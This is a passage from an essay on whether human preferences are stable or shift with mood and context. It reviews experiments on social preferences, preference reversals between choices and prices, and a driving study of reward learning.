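The way Falk and colleagues collected their answers gives some support to the stable-preference view. Each responder decided how to answer every possible offer before learning which one the proposer had made. Responders who planned to accept an even split and reject a mean offer had not yet received either, so a passing mood is unlikely to explain their choices. The second movers in the two-firm game, by contrast, reacted to a choice the other player had already made, and irritation may have affected them.

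### The same options with and without provocation

None of the driving studies had people choose between the same two options in different moods. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, came close with money. They recruited 200 students in Zurich, of whom 174 returned three months later for a second session. In each session, each student made 117 choices between two ways of dividing money with an anonymous player B. In 39 choices, B had done nothing beforehand. The other 78 offered the same pairs of divisions after B had given up a third. Giving it up was kind to the student in half of these choices and unkind in the other half.

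In one case where B was kind, B passed up a division of 550 and 530 points, losing points so the student could have more. The student chose either 1,050 points for themselves and 270 for B, or 690 for themselves and 390 for B. As in Falk and colleagues' experiment, the students answered assuming B had made this move.

Bruhin and colleagues describe a student's utility as

U = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × B's payoff

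The weight w has one base value if the student is ahead of B and another if the student is behind. A third parameter is added if B was kind, and a fourth if B was unkind. Choices follow the noisy-rational rule, with a consistency coefficient, σ. Here the data can determine σ as well as the weights, because the weights on the two payoffs must add up to 1.

They used a mixture model to describe the differences between people by sorting them into types. Each person keeps the same reward function throughout a session, whereas in the reward-dynamics model a person moves between several. Three types gave the clearest sorting. The table shows the estimates for the first session and then the second.

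| | Strongly altruistic | Moderately altruistic | Behindness averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of students | 41%, 36% | 47%, 54% | 12%, 10% |
| Weight on B when ahead | 0.46, 0.49 | 0.13, 0.10 | −0.15, −0.05 |
| Weight on B when behind | 0.16, 0.19 | 0.07, 0.06 | −0.44, −0.33 |
| Change if B was kind | 0.15, 0.10 | about 0 | 0.17, −0.03 |
| Change if B was unkind | −0.05, −0.08 | −0.03, −0.02 | −0.08, −0.02 |
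| Consistency, σ | 0.018, 0.019 | 0.032, 0.049 | 0.008, 0.015 |

For the behindness-averse type, only the weight when behind and σ differ reliably from zero. Bruhin and colleagues state that these students would pay 78 cents to reduce B's payoff by a dollar when behind, but applying their formula to a weight of −0.44 gives about 30 cents. Strong altruists would pay 86 cents to give B a dollar when ahead, and $1.59 if B had been kind.

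Based on the first-session estimates, a student of the strongly altruistic type in the example above would choose the more generous division about 8% of the time if B had done nothing and about 24% of the time after B's kind move.

People answering more carelessly could also produce that rise, since carelessness pulls every choice towards 50%. Bruhin and colleagues can tell carelessness from a response to kindness because they varied the price of helping. Carelessness makes expensive help more common and cheap help less common, while a response to kindness makes both more common. However, their model uses a single σ for all the games in a session, so it assumes that people were equally careful after kind and unkind moves.

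### Stability over three months

Bruhin and colleagues left out 14 students whose answers were too inconsistent to fit. Of the other 160, 121 (76%) belonged to the same type in both sessions. We would expect about 41% if the types had been reassigned at random in the same proportions. Moderate altruists kept their type most often (84%) and behindness-averse students least often (47%).

The response to kindness was less stable than the rest. In a model that treats all the students as alike, it fell from 0.072 in the first session to 0.029 in the second. In the three-type model, Bruhin and colleagues could reject the hypothesis that the types' shares and all the preference parameters had stayed the same (p = 0.009), but they could not reject it after excluding the response to kindness (p = 0.49). This is a problem for the view that a stable preference includes others' conduct, because the response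 to kindness is one of the two parameters that represent that conduct. The other, the response to unkindness, hardly changed (−0.042 in the first session and −0.043 in the second). The response to unkindness is the closer parallel to a driver who has just been cut off, though it is small compared with the average weight of about 0.25 on B's payoff when ahead.

A stable preference should also predict what people do in other games. In ten trust games, students chose whether to repay a player who had trusted them. Measures of personality, cognitive ability and demographics explained 6% of the variation in their choices. Adding predictions from the three types raised this to 35%. Estimates made separately for each student predicted choices no better than the three types did.

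Some of the model's predictions failed, mostly those about reciprocity. The behindness-averse students often repaid trust when doing so cost little, although the model predicted they would do so only by mistake. Both altruistic types punished unkind moves that the model predicted they would not punish. Bruhin and colleagues suspect that kindness and hostility were more obvious in these games and suggest adding a parameter for how kind an act seems.

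The three types may also be specific to students or to this set of choices. Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023), in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, studied 1,731 people broadly representative of French- and German-speaking Switzerland. They too found three types, but the largest, with 45–53% of people, was averse to inequality in both directions. Of the other two, one was altruistic and one was mainly selfish. The same types appeared in all four data sets, collected in 2017 and 2020.

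### Context in the feature or in the weight

Roboticists have built the idea of a stable preference into how a machine learns. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) give the example of a kitchen robot that may pass over a cold stove but should keep away from a hot one. They argue that the user's preference for safety over speed is the same in both cases, and that the heat changes only how much distance from the stove matters.

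"Calibrated features" represent this by adjusting the distance from the stove for the context before the reward function applies its weight. When the stove is off, the adjustment gives every distance the same value, so distance no longer affects the robot's choice. The robot learns the adjustment by showing the user two situations and asking which one better respects a particular feature, such as distance from the stove. It learns the weights from separate comparisons, in which the user chooses the situation they prefer overall.

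Suppose the adjustment multiplies the distance by a number k that depends on the heat. The contribution to the reward is then weight × k × distance. We can group k with the distance, so that the feature changes and the weight stays constant, or with the weight, so that the weight changes. The total is the same either way, so we cannot tell from choices about this one stove which grouping is right.

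Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also claim that the adjustment does not depend on the user's priorities, which could be tested against people's choices. On their view, a cold stove is equally irrelevant to someone who values speed and someone who values safety, so an adjustment learned in one task should work in another task with different weights. In simulations it did, and the method needed about a tenth as many preference questions as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy. But the researchers had designed the simulated users to have this structure.

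Twelve people then taught the system two adjustments, answering 100 questions for each. They rated the learned versions as closer to their own preferences than the unadjusted feature, with little improvement after 50 questions. The participants could teach context effects, but these differed between people, and only six of the 12 described broadly the same pattern for how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person. The study did not test whether their priorities stayed constant across contexts. The contexts were also physical. Heat changes what will happen to the robot, whereas another driver's rudeness may not change the physical risks of the next manoeuvre.

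### Preferences about a partner's conduct

In Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025, *Human-AI Collaboration*), the context was another agent's behaviour. The 287 participants played a game in which they and an AI partner clicked on moving targets to collect points for the team. One of the five kinds of partner ignored the human and took whatever was best for its own score, while the other four avoided targets that the human was already pursuing. Participants played with two partners and chose the one they preferred, first with one density of targets and then with another.

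Participants chose the partner that ignored them in only 20% of its pairings when targets were scarce and 23% when targets were plentiful. Yet teams with this partner had the highest average score when targets were scarce. Mayer and colleagues fitted a noisy-rational model to the choices. Neither the human's score nor the AI's score had a clear effect, but people tended to choose the partner whose score was closer to their own. They also minded falling behind the AI more than getting ahead of it, much as the Zurich students put less weight on B's payoff when they were behind. When targets were scarce, participants disliked partners that took targets the participants were pursuing.

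These results fit a stable preference that includes a partner's conduct. But equality may not be the cause, because Mayer and colleagues did not vary it separately from the partners' other behaviour. A partner that keeps out of the way is less annoying, and it also leaves more points for the human, which narrows the gap in points. Participants' ratings of their partners predicted more than 80% of the choices, while scores and other recorded behaviour predicted 62%, so people probably cared about something that the recorded measures did not capture.

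### How far redescription can go

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker took the fixed reading much further, proposing that economists treat tastes as constant over time and the same for everyone. They used changes in people's circumstances to explain addiction, habit, advertising and fashion, which seem to involve changes of taste. In their account, someone listens to more and more music because past listening has built up knowledge that makes each further hour more rewarding, not because their taste for music has changed.

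We could treat the impatient driver the same way. The driver has a stock of patience, each slow car uses some of it up, and waiting gets harder as the stock runs low. The driver's tastes stay constant. But nobody can observe the stock except through the choices it is supposed to explain, so we can always pick a level that fits.

Amartya Sen's work shows why we shouldn't reject redescription altogether. Suppose a polite guest takes an apple from a bowl of two but declines when only one is left. As with overtaking a slow car, the choices are consistent if "taking the last apple" counts as a separate option. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argues that preferences may depend on the process of choosing, including who chooses, and that people can still be maximising something. He adds that some regularities that standard models of rational choice assume will then need significant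 modification.

The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List distinguish two ways in which context can matter. It may change a person's motives, so that different properties of the options move them in different contexts. Or the person may have constant motives that concern the context itself, such as a wish not to be rude in the present company, as is probably true of Sen's guest. A driver who has been cut off may block the next car that tries to merge because they now care less about safety, which is a change in motive, or because they always want to deny rude drivers an advantage, which is a constant motive.

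If we can add any difference between two occasions to the description of the options, the claim that people's preferences are stable becomes true by definition. Suppose a driver overtakes on Monday and stays behind on Tuesday in identical traffic. We can define a function that gives "overtaking on Monday" and "staying behind on Tuesday" a value of 1 and everything else 0. The driver's choices maximise this fixed function, but we could construct one for any set of choices, and it doesn't help us predict what the driver will do on Wednesday.

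### Restrictions that restore a test

Researchers can test the claim only if they limit what the function may contain before they see the choices. In a 2014 experiment that borrows Stigler and Becker's title, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the researchers specified the relevant circumstance in advance. They randomly changed the opportunities open to people and examined whether this affected their competitiveness, confidence and attitudes to risk.

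Cox and colleagues' model contains such limits, because kindness depends on payoffs that anyone can calculate, and θ may only rise with it. If second movers had been more generous after greedy moves than after kind ones, that would have contradicted the model. The neutral benchmark is weaker, because Cox and colleagues estimated it from the same choices they wanted to explain. For the four games with different alternatives, they allowed a separate benchmark in each game. This gave the model eight adjustable numbers to fit eight acceptance rates, so a close fit is little evidence for the model. The rise in rejections from 4 to 20 is good evidence that the alternatives matter, but it does not test the model's explanation of why.

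As a remedy, they propose asking people who do not yet know their own role what a second mover can reasonably expect, and using the answers as the benchmark. Similarly, perceived kindness can explain Bruhin and colleagues' failed predictions only if someone measures it separately from the choices. Bruhin and colleagues had already begun to do this by asking students to rate B's move in 18 games on a five-point scale. The kind moves averaged between 3.8 and 4.8 and the unkind ones between 2.1 and 2.8. With ratings for the new games as well, researchers could test whether the revised model is wrong.

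A fixed preference about others' conduct also implies that people can state it in advance. A calm driver who imagines being cut off should give the same answer as one who has just been cut off, apart from noise. Bruhin and colleagues cite a survey of experiments by Brandts and Charness, which found that answers given in advance usually show effects qualitatively similar to those seen in reactions to real moves. This favours the fixed view, at least for games about money, where the provocation is mild. Experiments on conditional cooperation, in which people contribute more to a group when others do, can also collect answers in advance.

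In the studies of angry drivers, anger outlasted the provocation, so a function of others' present conduct alone cannot account for it. Adding past conduct to the function would not be enough, because recalling an event that had made them angry also changed how people drove, though no other driver had treated them differently. To keep the function fixed, we would have to add the driver's unobserved mood to it, which would make it equivalent to a mode-dependent preference.

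## The view that preferences are stable and the answers are noisy

The driver who usually stays behind but one day overtakes may want the same thing as ever, and may not be responding to the slow car. People often give different answers to the same question when asked it again. In a 1951 experiment that Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) describe in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, participants considered the same gambles up to 14 times over several weeks. In one gamble, they had a one-third chance of losing 5 cents and a two-thirds chance of winning a prize. One participant always refused when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16 cents. For prizes in between, this person accepted between 7% and 93% of the time.

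Random variation can also look like a systematic pattern. Loomes and Pogrebna imagine 100 people who are indifferent between a likely modest prize, an unlikely large prize and a certain sum of money. If a researcher then increases the sum slightly, they take the money over the modest prize 93% of the time but over the large prize only 73% of the time, because their answers about the large prize vary more. By chance, 12 or 13 people will choose in a circle, taking the large prize over the money, the money over the modest prize, and the modest prize over the large one. Only two or three will make the opposite three choices. A standard significance test on 12 people against 3 would wrongly suggest that people have circular preferences.

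So error alone can produce differences that favour one direction, and a researcher who finds such a difference has not shown that anyone's preference shifted. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic hold nearly the opposite view, that people often have no settled preference until someone asks for it. The main evidence in this dispute comes from experiments in which researchers ask people for the same preference in two ways. Other people's behaviour stays the same between the two questions, so a difference in the answers must come from noise or from the questions.

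### The two bets

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, compared people's choices between bets with the prices they put on them. One bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and another offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The safer bet is worth $3.95 on average and the riskier one $3.94.

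In the first experiment, 173 students chose between a safer bet and a long shot in each of six pairs. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Someone with a single preference ordering should put the higher price on the bet they chose. But 127 of the students (73%) gave the long shot the higher price every time they had chosen the safer bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but putting the higher price on the safer bet, was rare, and 144 students never made it.

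The students reversed even on choices that weren't close. They rated the strength of each choice from 1 to 4, and when they chose the safer bet, their ratings averaged 3.10 if the prices contradicted the choice and 3.06 if the prices agreed with it.

Real stakes did not remove the effect either. In another experiment, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel for money. They gave each choice and each price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the final round. Six always made the predicted reversal after choosing the safer bet, and five sometimes did. In a later study, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among customers of a Las Vegas casino. The economists Grether and Plott expected stronger incentives and stricter controls to weaken the effect, but it persisted in their experiment.

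### Whether error explains the reversals

Lichtenstein and Slovic considered the possibility that their students had stable preferences and simply made mistakes. They supposed that a proportion p of the true preferences favoured the safer bet. Choices misreported the true preference at one rate and prices misreported it at another. The first experiment gave these results:

| | Higher price for safer bet | Higher price for long shot |
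|---|---|---|
| Chose safer bet | 8.5% (a) | 42.5% (b) |
| Chose long shot | 3.1% (c) | 45.9% (d) |

Under this error model, the two error rates cancel out of the following formula:

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

The right-hand side is about 0.29, but p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25, so no value of p fits. The closest is p = 0.5, where the two kinds of reversal should be equally common whatever the error rates. But one kind made up 42.5% of the answers and the other 3.1%, so Lichtenstein and Slovic rejected error as the only cause of the reversals.

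However, their model assumes that people who prefer the safer bet make mistakes as often as people who prefer the long shot. Without that assumption, stable preferences can fit the table exactly. Suppose the prices contain no errors, so that students truly prefer the safer bet in 11.6% of cases and the long shot in 88.4%. If those who prefer the safer bet choose it 73% of the time, and those who prefer the long shot choose it 52% of the time, these rates reproduce all four numbers in the table.

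In this version most of the choices are close to coin flips, which fits badly with how strong the students said their preferences were. But the table alone cannot rule this version out. Researchers would have to repeat the choices to see whether people really answer at random.

### Preferences constructed by the question

Lichtenstein and Slovic explained the reversals by arguing that people think differently when they price bets than when they choose between them. Someone setting a price starts from the amount to win and lowers it to account for the chance of losing. People lower it too little, which hardly matters for a bet that nearly always wins but greatly inflates the price of a long shot. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point and can compare them feature by feature.

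A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this explanation. Students chose the safer bet 73% of the time when the long shot carried the larger possible loss, but only 34% of the time when the safer bet did. The difference in losses had no such effect on prices, while the ratio of the two prizes affected prices but not choices. Random error would not make people attend to losses in one task and winnings in the other.

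The experimenters also interviewed 11 of the students who had gambled for money and pointed out the inconsistency. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only after the experimenter explained how someone could exploit them by selling them the long shot at their own high price, letting them swap it for the safer bet they preferred, and buying that back at their own low price. The remaining two refused to change anything. One student said that choosing and pricing were "two different models". The six who gave way easily may have seen their answers as mistakes, but the other five seem to have meant both answers.

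Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, concludes that people often construct preferences while answering, rather than merely revealing them. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in a 2006 collection of papers also titled *The Construction of Preference*, add that people use whatever cues are available, including misleading ones. If so, a researcher who asks whether a driver "really" prefers to overtake may be asking about a preference that did not exist before the question.

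Weaker versions of the thesis leave more of a person's values intact. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, attribute most reversals to people overpricing long shots. They argue that people give payoffs more weight when pricing than when choosing because prices and payoffs are both amounts of money. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) compared prices with ratings of attractiveness. They found that, under some conditions, people valued prizes and probabilities the same way in both tasks but combined them differently, adding them when rating and multiplying them when pricing.

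Suppose the safer bet gets 9 for its probability and 2 for its prize, while the long shot gets 3 and 7. Adding the scores favours the safer bet by 11 to 10, but multiplying them favours the long shot by 21 to 18. The person's view of each prize and each probability stays the same, but their ranking of the bets depends on the task.

### Why stable preferences can give unequal proportions

Researchers have usually tested for stability by comparing the proportion of people who choose the safer option with the proportion who give it the higher valuation. If the proportions differ, they conclude that preferences are unstable or that one of the methods is biased. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) argue that this test is wrong unless the two methods are equally noisy.

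In their basic model, a person compares a lottery with a sure amount of money. Each person has an indifference value, the sure amount they want exactly as much as the lottery. Noise pushes this value up or down each time the person answers. In a choice, they take the sure amount if it exceeds their value at that moment. In a valuation, they state that value. The noise averages zero in both tasks, but its spread may differ between them.

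Suppose someone's indifference value is $12, and the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $4 in choices and $2 in valuations.

| Sure amount on offer | Chance of choosing it | Chance of valuing the lottery below it |
|---|---|---|
| $8 | 16% | 2% |
| $10 | 31% | 16% |
| $12 | 50% | 50% |
| $14 | 69% | 84% |
| $16 | 84% | 98% |

The person's preference is the same throughout, but the two columns agree only at $12. At lower amounts the person seems more cautious when choosing, and at higher amounts more cautious when valuing. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that, under common assumptions about how preferences and noise vary, the two proportions in a group likewise match only if the researcher offers exactly the group's average indifference value. Since researchers rarely know that value beforehand, they should expect unequal proportions even from people with stable preferences.

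### The same side of one half

In every row of the table, the two chances are either both at least one half or both at most one half. This holds whenever the noise is symmetric, that is, as likely to push the indifference value up by a given amount as down. If a person truly prefers the sure amount, only an upward push can reverse the answer, and upward pushes occur at most half the time in either task.

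O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that symmetric noise imposes no other restriction on a single person. Someone who picks the safer option 90% of the time in choices and 55% in valuations may therefore have a stable preference, even though the gap is 35 points. If the noise is symmetric, someone whose figures are 55% and 45% cannot have a stable preference, even though the gap is only 10 points. The same limit applies between two contexts. For the driver behind the slow car, carelessness could move the rate of overtaking towards 50% but not past it.

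The condition can fail if the noise is skewed, even if it averages zero. Suppose the indifference value is again $12, and noise in choices adds $3 to the lottery's apparent value three-quarters of the time and subtracts $9 the rest of the time. Offered $14, the person should take the money but does so only 25% of the time. If their valuations contain no noise, they value the lottery at $12, which is below $14, 100% of the time. The two probabilities are then 25% and 100%, although the person's preferences haven't changed. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that if noise only has to average zero, it could produce any pair of probabilities, so no result could count against stability.

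### Groups of different people

Most experiments report proportions for a group, and a group can violate the one-half condition even if every member satisfies it. Suppose 60% of people prefer the sure amount. They always choose it, but their valuations favour it only 55% of the time. The other 40% prefer the lottery. They choose the sure amount by mistake 45% of the time, but their valuations never favour it. Then 78% of the group choose the sure amount, but only 33% give valuations that favour it.

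In this example, the people who prefer the sure amount have noisier valuations, and the people who prefer the lottery have noisier choices. O'Donoghue and colleagues therefore derive three tests, with increasingly strong assumptions about how people differ. The first assumes only that noise is symmetric, and allows the two proportions to differ by up to 50 percentage points. The second also assumes that noise does not depend on what a person prefers. The third adds the assumption that indifference values are distributed symmetrically around their average, in which case the one-half condition applies to the group as a whole.

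They applied these tests to two sets of data. The first contains 323 earlier experiments, nearly all on preference reversals. The second contains 424 experiments from two recent studies, in which the same people made choices and gave valuations. The table shows how many experiments had results that stable preferences do not allow, with the number of statistically significant cases in brackets.

| Assumptions about noise and people | Share of possible results allowed | Earlier experiments outside | Newer experiments outside |
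|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric noise | Three-quarters | 11% (3%) | 1% (0%) |
| Also unrelated to preferences | Two-thirds | 16% (9%) | 4% (0.5%) |
| Also symmetric preferences | Half | 45% (20%) | 23% (12%) |

By comparison, the usual test for equal proportions rejects stability in 67% of the earlier experiments and 55% of the newer ones. Much of the apparent evidence for unstable preferences therefore depends on assuming that choices and valuations are equally noisy.

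Noise may also explain why experiments have usually found people more cautious in choices than in valuations, as they were in 72% of the earlier experiments and 80% of the newer ones. In the example of the $12 indifference value, this happens when choices are noisier than valuations and the amount on offer is low. Both conditions seem to hold in the newer data, where choices varied roughly twice as much as valuations and about 70% of the answers concerned amounts below the average valuation.

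### How little the group tests can detect

The small number of rejections is only weak evidence that preferences are stable. The strictest test allows half of all possible results, so results scattered evenly at random would fall outside that half about 50% of the time. Results from the earlier experiments fell outside it 45% of the time.

Significance is also hard to reach, because both proportions must differ reliably from one half, in opposite directions. With 100 participants, about the average for the earlier experiments, each must be roughly 8 points from one half, so 57% in choices and 20% in valuations would not be enough. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, students overall chose the safer bet 51% of the time and priced it higher 12% of the time, which would also fall short because 51% is too close to one half.

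The newer data allow stronger tests because they link each person's choices to their own valuations. O'Donoghue and colleagues first looked at people whose stated valuation was within about a dollar of the amount on offer. If that amount is below the group's average valuation, many of these people probably stated less than their true value, so they should choose the lottery more than half the time. They instead chose the safer option 55% of the time. When the amount was above average, they should have favored the safer option, and they chose it 63% of the time.

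The researchers then divided the data into 84 groupings, with an average of 815 people in each. Each grouping had one valuation question and four or six different amounts for the choices. They assumed joint normality, meaning that preferences and noise follow bell curves. Under this assumption, the share of people choosing the sure amount reaches 50% at the average indifference value for choices. Noise makes the share rise more gradually but does not move this midpoint, so noise of this kind cannot explain a difference between the midpoint and the average stated valuation.

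O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that the averages were equal in 65 of the 84 groupings (77%) with one estimation method and in 69 (82%) with another. In the same data, the strictest group test found significant instability in only 12% of experiments. Most of the experiments that passed that test had therefore not shown that preferences were stable, because their proportions were too crude to reveal the difference.

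But the linked answers don't support the traditional finding that choices make people more cautious than valuations do. Choices were the more cautious method in 54% of groupings by one estimate and 48% by the other. The direction depended on the options. When people compared a sure amount with a two-outcome lottery, they were more cautious in choices, by about $5 on average. With a three-outcome lottery, they were more cautious in valuations, by $11 to $16. Comparisons between two lotteries showed no consistent direction. If these differences are real, they suggest that a general rule about choices and valuations misses some of the ways the question affects the answer.

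### Separating noise from bias

Each of these tests combines stable preferences with assumptions about noise, so a rejection may mean that the noise assumptions are wrong. The normality assumption is doubtful here because stated valuations were skewed, with a median $2.77 above the mean. In a skewed group, the amount at which half the people choose each option is closer to the median than to the mean, so comparing it with the mean could produce a gap of a few dollars even if preferences were stable. A gap of $11 to $16 is harder to explain this way.

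Researchers can drop some of these assumptions if they ask people the same question several times. In Loomes and Pogrebna's second experiment, 184 people chose eight times between a 25% chance of £50 and an 80% chance of £12. They also chose repeatedly between each bet and various sums of money, and the researchers used these choices to infer what each bet was worth to them. Finally, they stated a value for each bet four times by moving a slider.

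The values inferred from choices mostly agreed with the direct choices between the bets. Only 13 people showed a reversal, 12 of them in the classic direction. When Loomes and Pogrebna instead used the median of each person's stated values, 117 people showed the classic reversal and one showed the opposite. Of the 117, 102 had chosen the safer bet all eight times. Someone choosing at random would do this only once in 256 attempts, so the coin-flip explanation of Lichtenstein and Slovic's table does not explain these reversals. Moreover, 85 people always chose the safer bet yet gave the long shot a median value above £12, the most the safer bet could pay.

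Symmetric noise cannot easily explain this, because it pushes valuations down as often as up, and taking medians should remove most of its effect. The stated values were also consistent with one another. People who gave a high value to one long shot tended to give a high value to another (a rank correlation of 0.92). But their stated values for the long shot were only weakly related to the values inferred from their choices (0.17). The average stated value was £18.32, while the average value inferred from choices for the same bet was £6.55.

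Such regular answers are also evidence against the strongest version of the constructed-preference thesis, that people improvise their preferences each time. These people had one fairly stable ordering when choosing and another when valuing. Loomes and Pogrebna don't claim that either ordering is the true one.

A defender of stable preferences could still reply that noise in valuations is skewed and usually raises the value people assign to a long shot. O'Donoghue and colleagues mention recent theories of this sort, in which imprecise thinking distorts answers by different amounts in different tasks while the underlying preference stays the same. But an error that pushes most answers in the same direction is a bias, and repeating the question does not average it away. As with redescribed preferences, researchers can test such a theory only if they predict the direction and size of the bias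 before seeing the answers.

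## The driving study that looked for the shift in ratings

Basu and colleagues tested the reward-dynamics model on ten people, who rated short videos of a car. They expected participants to like the driving that the model had learned for them, and some to like different driving depending on how the other cars behaved. Participants did like the learned driving, but their ratings did not depend significantly on mode.

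### From choices to ratings

Basu and colleagues first learned a general model with two modes from 50 hierarchical queries, in which a viewer watches a demonstration and then makes two linked choices. They started every participant with this model, which already favoured something like legal driving, and then adjusted it using that participant's answers. The paper does not report how many queries each person answered.

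The participants then answered rating questions, each of which opened with a demonstration of the user's car interacting with another car. Basu and colleagues intended the demonstration to set the participant's mode. After it, the participant saw five possible continuations of the drive and rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed with the statement "I would like to ride this car" for each one. Each continuation scored well under a different set of reward weights.

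| Continuations | Reward weights behind them |
|---|---|
| Two "learned" | The weights estimated for each of the two modes |
| Two "perturbed" | The learned weights plus random changes, with limits meant to keep the car on the road and away from other cars |
| One "random" | One of the learned sets plus much larger random changes |

Basu and colleagues kept the other car's behaviour the same across several questions but changed how the user's own car drove in the demonstration. They also randomised the demonstrations across questions. If modes matter, a participant's preference should tend to switch between the two learned continuations depending on the demonstration.

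### High ratings for the learned driving

Most participants rated both learned continuations high, the perturbed ones low and the random one lowest. Basu and colleagues report that the learned continuations' advantage was statistically significant, but they do not name the test they used.

The altered weights were easy to beat. According to Bıyık, the random changes had a standard deviation of half the length of the learned weight vector for the perturbed versions and twice its length for the random one. If the researchers changed each of the five weights separately by this much, and we ignore the limits on some weights, the total change was typically about 1.1 times the length of the learned vector in the perturbed versions (0.5 × √5) and 4.5 times its length in the random version. Changes this large can make a car drive strangely, which people can dislike without having a finely tuned preference.

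More importantly, nobody rated a continuation based on a single reward function fitted to the same answers. Basu and colleagues needed that comparison because they argue that several reward functions describe people better than one does. A single function would probably also have beaten the perturbed and random versions, because the two learned functions were so similar that either could have replaced both. The ratings show only that the method learned something about what people like, although the paper's closing summary cites the user study, together with the simulations, as evidence that the method can learn dynamic preferences.

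### Two modes that were nearly the same

To compare a participant's two learned reward functions, Basu and colleagues calculated

difference = (average reward in mode 1 − average reward in mode 2) / average reward in mode 1

where "average reward" is the reward of a drive whose features equal the averages in the query database. The difference was between 6% and 12% for every participant.

This number is less informative than it seems, because two reward functions can give the average drive the same reward and still favour different options in almost every choice. In the earlier example, a driver weighted clearance at 0.8 and progress at 0.3 when calm, and the other way round when hurried. If the average drive scored 2 on both features, its reward would be 2.2 in either mode, so the difference would be 0%. Yet this driver chose the cautious option 82% of the time when calm and 18% when hurried.

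The weights are better evidence that the modes were similar. In both modes, participants put a large negative weight on closeness to other cars and a large positive weight on speed. The two sets of weights pointed in roughly the same direction and differed somewhat in size, and Basu and colleagues did not find a significant difference between the sets for any individual. If one mode's weights were all 12% larger than the other's, a person would rank every pair of drives the same way in both modes, but would answer a little more consistently in the mode with the larger weights.

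A difference of 6% to 12% also doesn't show that the participants had two slightly different modes. The procedure always returns two sets of weights, even for a person who has only one, and two estimates of the same weights will rarely be identical when they are based on a limited number of noisy answers.

The ratings were no clearer. Participants sometimes rated the drive for one mode highly and sometimes the drive for the other, which fits Basu and colleagues' prediction as worded. But if the two drives were almost equally appealing, noise alone would give each the higher rating about half the time. The ratings would be evidence for modes only if the preferred drive varied with the viewer's mode, and Basu and colleagues found no significant relationship between the two. In his thesis three years later, Bıyık calls the results on this question "inconclusive".

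### Why no shift appeared

Basu and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that legal driving occupies a small part of the space of possible reward functions. They suggest that the queries mostly served to find that part, and that separating modes within it would take many more queries.

Their simulations make this plausible. In the experiment with randomly generated features, they drew each simulated user's two sets of weights independently, so the two modes usually had little in common. The plot for noisy users driving on simulated roads covers 2,000 queries, while the general model was based on 50. A method that can separate very different modes with that much data could easily miss the difference between similar modes with far less. Every participant's estimate also started from the same model of legal driving, which may have made the estimates more alike.

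Still, the law lets a driver overtake or stay behind, and keep a two-second gap or a four-second one. If seeing a car cut in had shifted participants' preferences between cautious and assertive driving, they could have shown it by rating a cautious legal drive against an assertive legal one. But the study may never have offered them that pair. The continuations came from the learned weights, so if the learning phase failed to separate the modes, the rating phase had almost nothing to test. The flat ratings therefore add little evidence beyond the similar weights.

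The other explanation is that the simulation was not realistic enough to provoke anger or frustration. In the earlier experiments on anger, participants drove the car themselves and spent a whole drive stuck behind slow traffic, while in this study they watched clips. Basu and colleagues report no measure of mood, so they could not check whether the demonstrations annoyed the participants.

Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) argue in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* that researchers who compare driving styles need a simulator that physically moves, because people judge speed and turning badly without the sensation of motion. They used such a simulator, but ten of their 42 participants had to stop because of motion sickness.

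The participants' preferences may also not have changed. They were rating a car they would ride in, and an angry person might drive aggressively yet still want to be driven calmly. Haselberger and colleagues mention earlier work in which people rated an aggressive style lowest whatever their mood. Their 32 remaining participants, who rode along simulated rural roads in two kinds of weather, tended to prefer a passive style.

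All three explanations predict what Basu and colleagues found, so the result does little to help us choose between them. But it is evidence against the idea that a short clip can greatly change most people's preferences, since even a crude method should have detected some sign of that.

### What ratings can hide

Even if the continuations had clearly differed, ratings would have been an awkward way to look for modes, because the researchers knew which demonstration came before each rating but not which mode the viewer was in. Not knowing the mode shrinks the visible effect, as it does with choices. If someone rates an assertive drive 6 when hurried and 4 when calm, the probabilities from the earlier example give average ratings of about 5.5 after a cut-off and 4.5 after a courteous encounter.

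The format may have weakened the effect further, because participants rated five continuations after each demonstration. If they watched the continuations one after another, then under the model as implemented, the demonstration would have set their mode only for the first continuation, and each continuation would have set the mode for the next.

People also use scales differently, so one person may give a 5 where another who is equally enthusiastic gives a 7. Basu and colleagues dealt with the simplest form of this problem by having each participant rate every kind of continuation. But an irritated person may rate everything more harshly without ranking the drives differently. A lower rating for one drive after a provocation is therefore weak evidence of a shift, and researchers have to check whether the gap between the ratings of two drives has changed.

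That makes noise a bigger problem. A change in a gap involves four ratings, two in each context. If each rating contains independent noise of the same size, the typical error in the change is twice the error in a single rating.

### How much repeat ratings vary

A single rating can contain considerable noise. Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009), in *I Like It... I Like It Not*, examined this noise in the ratings people give to recommender systems. In a later experiment, described in *Neuroscientific User Models* (2018), 67 people watched trailers for films and television shows and rated five of them five times each, with other trailers mixed in to make their earlier answers harder to remember. People gave a trailer the same rating every time in only 35% of cases. They used two different ratings in 50% of cases and three or more in 15%.

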